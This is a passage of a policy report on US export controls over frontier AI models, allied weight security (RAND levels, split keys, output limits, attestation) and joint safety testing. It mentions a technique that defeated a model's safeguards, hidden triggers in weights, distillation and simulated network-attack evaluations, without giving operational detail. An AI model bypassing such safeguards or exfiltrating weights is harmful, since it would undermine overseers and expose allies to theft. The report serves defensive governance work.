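Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic had promised to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on standards for new releases, and report malicious activity. It had also trained a new filter, which it said blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Commerce reserved the right to restore the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal.

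Since the last directive, Anthropic has changed its privacy policy so that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). If the company can identify foreign users, it could obey a similar directive by cutting off only those users. Allies would then lose access without the outcry from American customers that a complete shutdown causes.

### The government's security case

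David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, gave the fullest public defence of the directive. In his account, as described in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that the safeguards could fail, and Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Sacks argued that the failure made a cyber weapon usable and that export control was a last resort. If he was right, speed mattered, because a foreign intelligence service needed only an ordinary account to exploit the failure.

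Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that weaker models could find them too, naming its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. If a Chinese model could find the same flaws, blocking two American models would have done little to keep that ability from an adversary.

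Neither account is independent. Anthropic had a product to defend and ran the comparison itself, while the government never published its evidence. Anthropic reports that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong, which supports the company's position. But strong safeguards can still have one serious weakness, so CAISI's opinion doesn't show that officials were wrong to worry on 12 June.

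The directive's breadth is harder to defend than its urgency. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick whether his department had judged other models by the same standard. They also asked what evidence there was of a risk from foreign military intelligence. Part of his legal case depended on that risk.

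### Is using a model an export?

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal powers that Lutnick cited. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

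Lawyers call this kind of notice an "is informed" letter. Commerce has often sent them to chip companies about particular customers in China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains, but had never sent one this broad. A letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new rule normally needs, which makes it useful in an emergency but also easy to misuse.

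The main legal objection is that Anthropic wasn't exporting anything, because the weights never left its servers. BIS concluded in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software wasn't an export if the user received no technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that companies relied on these opinions and that BIS still had them on its website in June 2026.

The Harvard Law Review essay strengthens the objection by comparing AI models with ordinary software. The deemed-export rule covers source code but not object code, the version that computers run. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct something like the source from object code, slowly and with difficulty, but the law doesn't treat that possibility as a release. Using a model online reveals even less about how it was built.

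The government could answer that users can copy a model's abilities without its weights. In distillation, a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. American developers have accused Chinese companies of doing this, so the concern is real. But this argument would apply to almost any useful model, and officials had cited the failure of Fable's safeguards to justify the directive.

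Rozenshtein considers a narrower theory, in which some of the model's answers are themselves controlled technology. The EAR covers information needed to develop or use controlled items, and working attack code might qualify. On this theory, BIS could require a licence for dangerous answers. To justify blocking all foreign use, BIS would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't separate those answers from harmless ones, the point the two sides disputed.

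On 15 June, before the letter was public, Rozenshtein wrote that the legal basis was plausible on its face. After Bloomberg published the letter the next day, Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, argued that it was so badly drafted that it might not cover online access, according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*. His objection looks strong under the regulations as they stood in June, but no court has ruled on it.

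Legion, a start-up that makes software for lawsuits, sued the government in Washington on 23 June after its employees in Canada lost access to Fable, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Legion dropped the case once access returned, as its lawyers confirm in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so the court never ruled on that argument. Commerce can therefore use the same legal theory again, and a developer that depends on the government's goodwill may again prefer to negotiate.

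### Later rules and a bill in Congress

Congress could settle the question by giving BIS clear authority over remote access. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill would let BIS license remote use of controlled items and punish violations. It was still pending at the end of June and doesn't appear to have become law since.

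The bill's supporters mainly want to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips through the cloud. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a policy brief, argues that the Senate's version defines cloud services too narrowly to do even that. Critics of the June directive cite the bill as evidence that BIS lacks this power today. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes write an agency's existing power into law to end a dispute about it.

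BIS took a different approach in its rule of 19 November. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know a data centre will use them to provide a large amount of computing to companies based in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, including China. The threshold, equivalent to roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips, is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip capacity. The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS narrowed its old position on remote access but did not entirely reverse it.

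The November rule affects B and C mostly when they buy chips to host a copy of the weights. If C rents space in a commercial data centre that also has large Chinese customers, the chip supplier may need a licence. The rule doesn't treat an ally's online use of an American model as an export, so the theory behind the June directive remains unsettled.

### AUKUS and the arms rules

AUKUS members have an exemption from ITAR licensing. Congress provided for it in December 2023, on condition that Britain and Australia had export controls comparable to America's. The State Department certified both countries in August 2024, and the exemption took effect on 1 September. It replaces individual licences for many transfers among the three countries, including classified ones that meet separate security rules.

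Only approved organisations can use the AUKUS exemption from US export licensing. An American sender must be registered with the State Department, and a British or Australian recipient must be on a list of authorised users. The item has to stay within the three countries. A university laboratory that joins a test at short notice might not yet be approved, even if its researchers have clearances and its government wants them to take part.

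The exemption doesn't cover items on an Excluded Technologies List, which includes certain missile technology, measures that prevent tampering with equipment, some countermeasures, and the source code for some military systems. The list has no general entry for AI, but a model trained to defeat a particular missile could fall under another entry. It's unclear whether weights would count as source code. People can't read them, which makes them like object code, but whoever has them can alter the program, as with source code.

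BIS had made a similar change to the EAR in April 2024, when it removed most licence requirements for dual-use exports to Britain and Australia. Neither concession helped in June 2026, because the ITAR exemption didn't apply to a commercial model and Lutnick's letter covered every foreign person, whatever the ordinary rules for their country.

AUKUS members still need the most permission for re-exports. If an authorised user in Britain wants to give an American defence item to France, it must first ask the State Department for permission, and it may also need a British export licence. Britain has an open general licence (a standing permission that exporters register to use) for transfers to authorised users in Australia and the US, but it doesn't cover transfers to France. British export controls generally don't apply to showing technology to foreigners inside the country (a "deemed export"),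 except in cases connected with weapons of mass destruction.

Australia went further to align its law with the American system. Amendments passed in 2024 made it an offence to supply controlled technology to some foreigners inside Australia without a permit, or to pass on certain controlled items abroad after they have left Australia. Maximum penalties include ten years in prison. Exceptions cover British and American recipients and people from about 25 other countries. During the debate, researchers objected that the law would make it harder to work with people from anywhere else. An Australian AI laboratory can now share controlled technology more easily with British and American colleagues, but faces new checks when sharing it with some other foreign colleagues.

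### Who is a trusted partner?

The G7 leaders met in France while Fable and Mythos were offline. On 15 June several delegations discussed wider access for "trusted partners", mainly with Lutnick, according to a Reuters report based on diplomatic sources, which The Jerusalem Post carried as *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. One source said the partners might be countries or companies.

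Whether Washington approved individual companies or whole countries would matter a great deal to an allied testing institute. If it approved companies one by one, it could vet each user, and a developer could enforce the list through customer accounts. But a British bank might then get access to Mythos before the British government's testers did. Approving whole countries would avoid that problem, though officials would still have to decide which organisations in each country qualified and whether foreign employees counted.

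The talks produced no published agreement. Once the controls ended, Anthropic went back to its plan to offer Mythos to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*. The European Union was still negotiating for access to Mythos, though it already had OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should help shape the controls instead of having them imposed.

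For joint testing, the most useful part of any such scheme would be a promise of notice before permission is withdrawn. An institute could plan around a licence that expires on a known date, but not around a sudden withdrawal. UK AISI found in September that being a close ally does not guarantee such notice.

### The same requests from B and C

Suppose A applies American law, B is a member of AUKUS, and C belongs to NATO but not AUKUS. C is not Canada, which has its own, older ITAR exemption. B and C ask A's developer for the same things.

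| Request | B, in AUKUS | C, in NATO only |
|---|---|---|
| Remote access to the public model | No licence, unless BIS orders one | No licence, unless BIS orders one |
| A copy of the ordinary weights | Probably no licence | Probably no licence |
| A flaw in port software, reported for repair | Usually no licence | Usually no licence |
| An adapter that helps a warship aim its missiles | AUKUS exemption, if both parties are enrolled and the adapter isn't excluded | State Department licence |
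| American engineers to install the adapter | AUKUS exemption, on the same conditions | Agreement approved by the State Department |
| Permission to give the adapter to the other ally | State Department approval, and possibly a licence from B | State Department approval, and possibly a licence from C |

B's port tests need only remote access and red-team findings. These would normally require no export licence even if B weren't in AUKUS, so membership helps B very little with this kind of work. B's testers should worry more about an individual order from BIS, and they could ask for a contract term requiring the developer to pass on any warning immediately.

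Sending C the copy of the ordinary weights it wants for its ships probably requires no licence. C is a military intelligence user, but the EAR's restrictions on such users are aimed at countries such as China and Russia. C's own staff can then retrain the model on its intercepted messages without the State Department's permission, although classification rules and the developer's contract may still prohibit this.

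If C adds A's radar recordings to the training data, and those recordings are technical data under ITAR, the State Department could argue that the new weights are technical data too, however small a share of the training data the recordings made up. C would then need American permission to give the model to B, even though C did the training and supplied most of the data. Training a separate adapter on each ally's data would help here too, because only the adapter trained on A's recordings would clearly fall under American arms rules.

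Delays are also likely to hurt C more than B. Suppose the State Department must license each version of the missile adapter separately, and takes 60 days to do so once that version is finished. If the developer releases a new version every 90 days, C will have the latest one for only 30 days out of every 90, while B can receive each version at once under the exemption. C should therefore apply for an agreement that covers several years of updates and states how much the adapter may change before the developer has to ask again.

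## Protecting weights held in more than one country

Suppose C gets its permissions and the developer sends a copy of the weights for C's ships. The weights would then exist in two countries, and a thief would need only one of the copies. The developer therefore has to judge how well C will guard its copy before sending it. C also has reason to check the developer's security, because a theft from the developer would let an adversary study the model that C's ships rely on.

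### Five classes of attacker

Most discussions of weight security use the scale that RAND published in 2024. RAND interviewed about 30 experts, listed 38 ways to steal weights, and sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and abilities. Each security level matches one class, so a system at security level 3 (SL3) can probably stop attackers in the third class and below.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
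|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Access controls, multifactor login, encrypted files |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights on servers only, never on laptops; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | A few central copies; software that lets staff use the weights without reading them; two independent layers of defence |
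| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies, which can mount more than 100 a year | Physical separation; hardware limits on outgoing data; four layers |
| SL5 | The handful of operations that the most capable states treat as top priority | A fully isolated network; nobody works alone; eight layers |

A layer of security counts as independent only if it is expected to hold after all the others have failed. Strength in one area doesn't make up for weakness in another, so secure software won't help if a technician takes a bribe.

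The experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels and disagreed about the two highest. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. SL4 and SL5 are therefore informed judgements that nobody has fully tested. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. It also offered its lists of measures as guidance, not as a compliance standard, so a host's claim to be "at SL4" has no official backing.

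### A draft standard for the top level

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, brings together security staff from leading developers, data-centre companies and government specialists. Its preliminary draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes an attack equivalent to 1,000 people working for years, with expertise well ahead of public knowledge and a budget of up to $1 billion. The task force wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, so the draft concentrates on what takes longest to arrange, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting.

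Under the draft, the developer's most sensitive network has no outside connection. Within that network, the weights stay in "weight enclaves", each inside a single building. Machines in the enclaves run only code that staff have tested and signed. Researchers elsewhere on the network can send requests to the model, but hardware limits how much data comes back. The buildings follow American rules for rooms that hold the most sensitive intelligence, with interlocking doors, no wireless devices and shielding against electronic emissions. Traffic between sites passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic.

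Weight enclaves are not allowed to connect directly to each other. Anything too large for the outgoing limit has to travel on encrypted physical media. If allies adopted this rule, each new version of a model would need a courier, as the delivery to Los Alamos did.

Several parts of the design don't exist yet. The draft requires AI chips that keep their memory closed to the computer they are plugged into, even if an attacker controls that computer. Thiergart and colleagues report that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the main processor for this protection, and that commercial security designs don't cover physical attacks. Chipmakers have to add such features before they finalise a design, so buyers can't have them added later. There is also no reliable way to screen incoming data for material meant to corrupt a model.

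Staff vetting is another gap. The draft has five tiers of staff, with repeat checks every 18 months for the lowest and every 13 months for the highest. But a private company can't investigate people the way a government can. The task force lists how to screen non-American staff and foreign offices to an equivalent level as an open question. An allied host would need that question answered before it could claim to meet the standard.

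### What developers reach today

Security reviews place OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, according to a Financial Times report of 4 December 2026 described in Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (2026). The newspaper's sources for the rating were two unnamed people familiar with the matter. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) gives the same rating, but Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) puts both companies below SL3. "At or just below" is probably closer to the original report, since two accounts share it.

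*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary, also puts the leading companies at roughly SL3. It describes how an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026, on the day its limited release began. CBS News reported in September 2026 that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, had broken into OpenAI (*3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*). Getting into a company's systems is much easier than stealing its weights, but neither group had the resources of a state.

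Google DeepMind's published framework recommends protecting its models at levels ranging from about SL2 to about SL4 as they become more capable. AI Lab Watch, which monitors developers' safety promises, says the highest target applies roughly when AI can do AI research with almost no human involvement. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that the framework doesn't specify the security measures for each level, because the company expects them to change substantially. An ally therefore can't tell from the framework what protection a given model has.

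*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) describes how OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to improve their security by recruiting people with experience of state espionage. Such staff can improve vetting and monitoring fairly quickly, but they can't shorten the years it takes to design a chip.

SL3 isn't meant to stop the state agencies that worry defence ministries most. If C built an SL4 vault for its copy, an adversary might steal the same file from the developer instead. The vault would still be worth having, because C's retrained version may contain traces of messages C has intercepted, and the developer has no copy of that version.

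### Is a classified network enough?

Judging by RAND's lists, the classified network that C's ships already run would not be enough to keep the weights safe, because government security standards appear there as single measures among many. FedRAMP High, the strictest baseline for ordinary American government cloud services, is one measure at SL4. Protection equivalent to that for compartmented Top Secret intelligence is one measure at SL5. A room with that protection would still need limits on outgoing data, special hardware and several more layers of defence to reach SL5.

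Accreditation is an official's decision that a system is safe enough to hold information at a given classification. It was designed for networks on which many cleared people open, copy and forward documents as part of their jobs. Jack Teixeira, a junior American airman with a Top Secret clearance, had permission to use an accredited network. In 2023 he posted classified documents from it in an online chat group.

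Allies can restrict access to weights much more strictly than access to documents, because almost nobody needs to read the weight file. People need the model's answers, which a machine can produce without showing anyone the weights.

| Subject | What accreditation usually checks | What weight protection also needs |
|---|---|---|
| People | Clearance and need to know | A very short list of people who can copy the file |
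| Outgoing data | Correct markings and approved connections | A hardware limit on total volume |
| Software | Approved products, configured and updated | Review of every program that touches the weights |
| Data in use | Access controls on the computer | Chips that protect the weights while the model runs |
| Oversight | Reports to the host's own officials | Evidence that the owner can check |

At SL3, RAND would let 50 people work directly with weights on an isolated network, but only 20 make copies. Some of its experts wanted to cut access to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. A warship's network could have hundreds of users, so C would have to separate the model's machine from the rest of the ship's network.

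A classified network has advantages that most companies lack, including armed guards, isolation from the internet and vetting backed by government powers. C could therefore be better protected than the developer against a bribed employee, though less able to stop someone from quietly copying a large file. If C added the missing measures to its existing network, it might reach SL4 sooner than a company starting from an ordinary office.

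### Coalition networks and their gateways

Allies on a joint operation usually connect their national networks instead of building a single new one. NATO's approach, Federated Mission Networking, grew out of the network that coalition forces used in Afghanistan. It consists of common standards and procedures that let each country bring its own equipment and exchange messages, maps and orders from the start of a mission. The American equivalent, the Mission Partner Environment, is meant to replace networks that the US built for separate coalitions.

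A federation of national networks suits remote access better than shared copies of the weights. One member could host the model and let another member's officers query it over the shared network, while the weights stayed on the host's machines. If every member stored a copy, the weights would be only as safe as the worst-run national network, and no member would have authority to fix another's network.

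Gateways connect networks that have different owners or classifications. A guard is a gateway that checks each item against rules on, for example, its format, its marking and the countries that may receive it. A data diode is hardware that lets data travel in only one direction. Guards work well for short, predictable messages, such as a ship's position. They don't work for model weights, because no filter can detect whether a trillion numbers contain a hidden trigger or intercepted messages.

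A guard can at least check that an incoming weight file carries the developer's digital signature and appears on an approved list. It can also block large outgoing files and count everything that leaves. C should give the model its own gateway, because a busy shared gateway would have to allow so much traffic that a theft could go unnoticed.

### Isolation, keys and trusted chips

The first defence is to run the model on a machine used for nothing else. At SL4, RAND recommends removing cameras, speakers and Wi-Fi hardware, blocking spare ports, and keeping phones and laptops out of the area. C's ships have no outside connection, which helps, but crews still carry data aboard and contractors still make repairs. At SL5, staff must keep the machine isolated even if that means leaving it broken. A captain who needs the model during a battle may not accept that rule, so C should decide before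 its ships sail who can override it.

Encryption protects the file while it is stored or sent. The owner can also split the key so that no single person or government can unlock the file. Thiergart and colleagues suggest this kind of split control for sensitive operations. One common method, devised by the cryptographer Adi Shamir, can be pictured with a straight line on a graph. The key is the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis, and each holder gets one point on the line. Any two holders can combine their points to draw the line and find the key. A holder with only one point learns nothing about the key, because lines through that point can cross the axis at any height.

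Suppose the developer, A's government and C's navy each hold one share, and a thief has a 5 per cent chance of obtaining each share. If any two shares unlock the file, the thief has about a 0.7 per cent chance of getting enough of them (3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³). Requiring all three would cut this to about 0.01 per cent. But if each holder also had a 5 per cent chance of losing its share, the file would have about a 14 per cent chance of becoming unusable (1 − 0.95³), compared with 0.7 per cent under the two-share rule. These figures assume that the holders' risks are independent.

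Split keys would protect the weights much better during delivery and in port than at sea. If one of C's ships loses power at sea, it may need the key to restart the model, so it would have to carry two shares, and then C alone would control the file. C will also want new keys for its retrained version, because otherwise the developer and A's government could together unlock a model trained on C's intercepts.

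A machine has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and the chip then becomes the main protection. Before releasing the decryption key, the owner can check the chip's software through remote attestation, which secure enclaves also use for private tests. The chip produces a fingerprint of its software and signs it with a secret signing key that the manufacturer built in. The owner's system releases the decryption key only if the fingerprint matches an approved version.

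This lets a developer check software in another country without sending an inspector. The check is less convincing when the host is a government that could take the chip to a laboratory, because current commercial designs don't promise to resist physical attack. Several approved operations might also together reveal data that none would reveal alone. Thiergart and colleagues cite a 2024 research design, Ascend-CC, in which the chip also checks the order of operations. Ascend-CC is designed for Huawei's chips, which few allied defence ministries would buy, but other manufacturers could adopt the idea.

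As a more complete solution, RAND favours a sealed device that stores the weights, runs the model and has no function for releasing the file. C could then use the model at sea without being able to copy it, much as an F-35 buyer can fly the aircraft without its source code. The device could also allow limited retraining. RAND knew of no working example in 2024, and one still seems some way off, given the chip features that the SL5 draft lists as missing.

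### Limits on outgoing data

A limit on outgoing data works even if every other defence has failed unnoticed, because a model's weights are much larger than its answers. Copying two terabytes of weights takes about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits (1.25 gigabytes) a second, but about 23 days at 1 megabyte a second.

| Speed limit | Full file, 2 terabytes | Compressed copy, 0.5 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes | 7 minutes |
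| 1 megabyte a second | 23 days | 6 days |
| 5% of the weights a year (RAND, SL4) | 20 years | 5 years |
| 1% of the weights a year (RAND, one option at SL3) | 100 years | 25 years |

The calculations assume that a thief can use the whole connection, without interruptions or technical overheads. The last column is included because RAND warns that a copy storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16 can still perform well. Part of a model may also be useful on its own, so RAND advises setting limits as if the file were at least ten times smaller. On that basis, the SL4 limit would delay theft of the 2-terabyte model by about two years.

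A 23-day transfer time gives defenders a chance to stop a theft only if someone would notice a connection running at full speed for that long. A monitoring team that checks the logs monthly might not find out until the whole file had left the network.

At SL5, RAND allows up to 50 gigabytes a month to leave the isolated network in any form. At that rate, the compressed copy could be moved out in only ten months, so the limit's effectiveness depends heavily on the rule that several people must review and approve each transfer.

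The experts disagreed sharply about whether such limits would cripple legitimate work, which depends on how much output the work needs. A limit of 5 per cent of 2 terabytes a year allows about 3.2 kilobytes a second, or roughly 800 tokens of text. That is plenty for a small test team and probably for a ship. NATO's use of OpenAI's models has averaged up to 116,000 tokens a second, counting both questions and answers. Even if answers made up only a tenth of that, they would be about 15 times the limit.

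Hosts can reduce the bandwidth they need by processing answers before sending them. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning and combining results inside the enclave. A joint test that releases only its scores might send just a few kilobytes.

### Two-person rules, deliveries, logs and updates

The SL5 draft requires two authorised people to be present in the most secure areas at all times, and one of the most highly vetted staff to take part in any operation on the weights. At a shared site, the pair could come from different countries, which would make it harder for them to conspire, but both would need clearance for whatever else the room contains. On C's ships, both would be from the same crew, perhaps under the same commander, so the rule would offer less protection.

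Software needs a similar rule. By SL4, RAND would require two people to approve any change to sensitive code, and a wait of at least 24 hours before the change takes effect, so that others have time to object.

When a delivery arrives, the host should check that nobody has altered it. The developer uses a mathematical function to compute a short fingerprint of the file, signs the fingerprint and sends it by a separate route. C recalculates the fingerprint on arrival and compares the two. Changing even one of the model's trillion numbers would change the fingerprint. At a reading speed of 2 gigabytes a second, the check takes about 17 minutes, so C could repeat it whenever a ship returns to port. A match proves that C has the file the developer sent, but C can only investigate whether the original contained hidden triggers by testing the model.

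C should make the same comparison for the software around the model. RAND recommends keeping a protected master copy and often comparing the working copy with it, since a mismatch may be the first sign of a break-in or a mistake.

The owner will also want to know what happens to its file after delivery. At SL4, logs go through a one-way connection to a separate system, where staff on the original machine can't edit them. An ally might let its own officials review these logs but refuse to send them abroad, since they could reveal what it asked the model and the timing of its operations.

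A compromise would be to log what happens to the weights and leave out the prompts. The log could record each time someone loads or copies the weights, uses a key or changes the software, as well as the total volume of outgoing data. Each entry would include a fingerprint of the one before, so deleting or altering an entry would break the chain. C could send the developer only the latest fingerprint each week and show the full log to an agreed inspector months later. The inspector could then confirm that C hadn't rewritten the entries, but not that the machine had recorded everything.

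Updates conflict with isolation because every fix has to cross the barrier that keeps attackers out. RAND's SL3 benchmark allows seven days to install critical security updates on working systems, and a ship on a three-month patrol could meet that deadline only by updating at sea. C could receive a signed package on encrypted media, test it on a spare machine ashore, and have two people install it. The working machine should refuse older versions, or an attacker could reintroduce a flaw the developer has already fixed. C should also keep the previous version under lock in case the new one fails, and reinstalling it should require approval from both C and the developer.

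### Three hosts and one file

So far, each host in the invented example has had a 2 per cent yearly chance of losing the weights. Suppose the figure is 3 per cent instead, and the developer, B and C all hold copies. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them loses the weights in a given year is 1 − 0.97³, or 8.7 per cent. If one host's risk rises to 10 per cent, that chance becomes 1 − (0.97 × 0.97 × 0.90), or 15.3 per cent.

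The weakest host deserves attention first, because bringing its risk back to 3 per cent would lower the total risk from 15.3 to 8.7 per cent, while halving the risk at both stronger hosts would lower it only to 12.7 per cent. Given the reported ratings, the weakest host could just as well be the developer as the newest or smallest country.

These percentages are invented, and the calculation treats each country as one host. If C put copies on five ships, each with its own 3 per cent risk, there would be seven hosts and the chance of at least one theft would be 19.2 per cent. The risk also grows over time. Three hosts at 3 per cent a year each have about a 37 per cent chance of at least one theft between them over five years, if nothing changes.

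The hosts' risks are not independent if they share suppliers. Suppose each host's 3 per cent risk of theft consists of a 2 per cent risk of its own and a 1 per cent risk that someone defeats a security product all three use. The chance of at least one theft is then 1 − (0.99 × 0.98³), or 6.8 per cent, which is lower than if the risks were independent because some of the thefts would happen together. But a product that protects three copies is a more attractive target. If that raised the shared risk from 1 to 5 per cent, the total would be 10.6 per cent. Sharing the product makes the allies worse off once the shared risk passes about 3 per cent.

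A shared failure would also expose all three hosts' copies at once. If the risks are independent, the chance of all three hosts losing their copies in the same year is about 3 in 100,000, but a 1 per cent shared risk raises it to at least 1 in 100. Losing all three matters most when each ally has retrained its copy on different secrets, because a thief would then gain something new from every host.

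B and C would gain more from mixing suppliers within each site than from using different suppliers at their two sites. If two encryption devices in a row each have a 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both have one is 1 in 10,000. Two devices from the same manufacturer may share the flaw, which would put the chance back near 1 in 100.

### Know-how that travels with the weights

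C can't run the file without operating instructions and software that fits the model to its computers. To retrain the model well, it may also need advice from the developer's engineers. Some of this knowledge could help a rival build a better model of its own.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the five security levels to algorithmic know-how. It estimates that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. An adversary who stole those methods could save years of work. The methods are also harder to guard than weights, since they exist in code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Limiting outgoing data does not stop an engineer from explaining a training method in conversation.

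The main remedy is to divide the knowledge so that few people have all of it. C's crews need to know how to start the model and recognise a fault. Its retraining team needs tools for adjusting the weights, and the developer could supply these tools as finished programs without source code. Neither group needs the original training recipe. The developer should keep a list of who has received what, to limit the spread and to help investigators if something leaks.

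Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that an organisation might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its know-how at level 2. That choice is harder when a host has a full copy, because the weights can reveal some of the methods used to create them. At the highest levels, protecting know-how could mean restricting researchers' travel and conversations. Those restrictions would hinder allies more than a company working alone, because joint testing depends on specialists from different countries talking freely about what they have found.

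Protecting the weights doesn't stop a rival from training its own model on the original model's answers, a technique called distillation. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, warned that Chinese AI companies were doing this to leading American models (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). The public version of a model is much more exposed to such copying than one on a closed military network. Allies should therefore not assume that securing the weights will keep all of a model's abilities from an adversary.

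### How allies could check one another

A host's promise to follow these rules is worth more if someone else can check it. The SL5 draft lets a company's own security chief certify a site, and the task force itself asks whether that gives meaningful assurance. Independent checks are harder to arrange between governments, because a host won't readily show foreigners the weaknesses of a classified site.

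Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied security rules in seven American settings, including the nuclear, chemical and health care industries. They found that these rules work best when a capable body is in charge, requirements are clear, checks are real and failure has consequences. They also set out four approaches for American AI developers, which allies could adapt.

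| Approach | How allies could use it | Checks | Consequence of failure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | A treaty with a joint inspectorate | Inspections, audits and government attempts to break in | Penalties or suspension | Slow to agree; intrusive |
| Authorisation for government use | Weights go only to hosts with a current authorisation | Outside assessor, regular scans and renewal | Loss of authorisation | Covers only those who want access |
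| Industry certification | Data centres and suppliers join a common scheme | Outside audits and incident reports | Public loss of certificate | Standards may be weak |
| Self-regulation with government help | Allies exchange security plans and warnings | None required | None | Depends on trust |

Mitch and colleagues rate government enforcement as both the most secure option and the most burdensome. They assume a regulator that can punish a company. A government can't fine an ally's navy, so the main sanctions between allies are to withhold the next model or demand the return of the current one, though the host may have kept a copy. Inspections are more realistic than penalties and have a precedent in NATO's security office, which already inspects how member countries protect the alliance's classified information.

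Authorisation probably suits shared weights best, because C wants the weights and the developer can refuse to send them. The developer should have to pass the same assessment as C. Otherwise, C could spend heavily on guarding a file that is easier to steal from the developer. Industry certification could cover the suppliers that both sides use, but it would be a poor substitute for checking a warship.

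The assessors could review documents and also run practical tests. For SL4, RAND recommends that a host's own staff regularly test the barriers by trying to remove information from the protected machine. A mixed team could do this with a dummy file of random numbers the same size as the weights. The host would keep the detailed results, because they would reveal its weaknesses. The partners would learn only whether the host had passed and the deadline for fixing any problems.

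C could make the inspection easier by scheduling it before the intercepted messages arrive. Assessors could examine an empty machine room, watch two crew members install the dummy file and measure how quickly data can leave. C would then seal the equipment and load its secrets. After that, the developer would rely on the chip's attestation and the weekly log fingerprints. Its assessors would return only when the authorisation was due for renewal or the equipment changed.

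## Running joint safety tests

Good security protects a model from theft but doesn't make it safe to use, so A, B and C also have to test it. Joint testing is most useful if they can compare their results. If B's team reports that the model can break into a port's network and A's team reports that it can't, the allies need to know whether the teams tested different versions, asked different questions or got different results by chance.

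### Building a comparable test

The partners start by agreeing what they want to find out and which result would change a decision. B might ask whether the model can take control of a harbour crane without human help, and decide in advance that more than one success in 20 attempts would keep the model off B's networks. If B set the limit after seeing the scores, it could choose one that gave the answer it wanted.

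They then write the questions and include some that an older model has already answered. If the older model's score on those questions has changed, something is wrong with the equipment or the scoring. When only A and B may see the full set, C's team can still contribute questions, but it can't check whether the other questions are fair.

Next, everyone has to test the same version of the model, and its name isn't enough to identify the version. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that in May 2026 a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed UK AISI's simulated network attack in six of ten attempts, up from three in April. It also completed a second attack in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. Two allies that tested different versions of "Mythos Preview" that spring could have honestly disagreed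 about what it could do.

The two results could also have differed by chance. Three successes in ten attempts give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 7 to 65 per cent for the true success rate, and six in ten give an interval of about 26 to 88 per cent. The newly solved attack is better evidence of improvement than the higher score on the old one.

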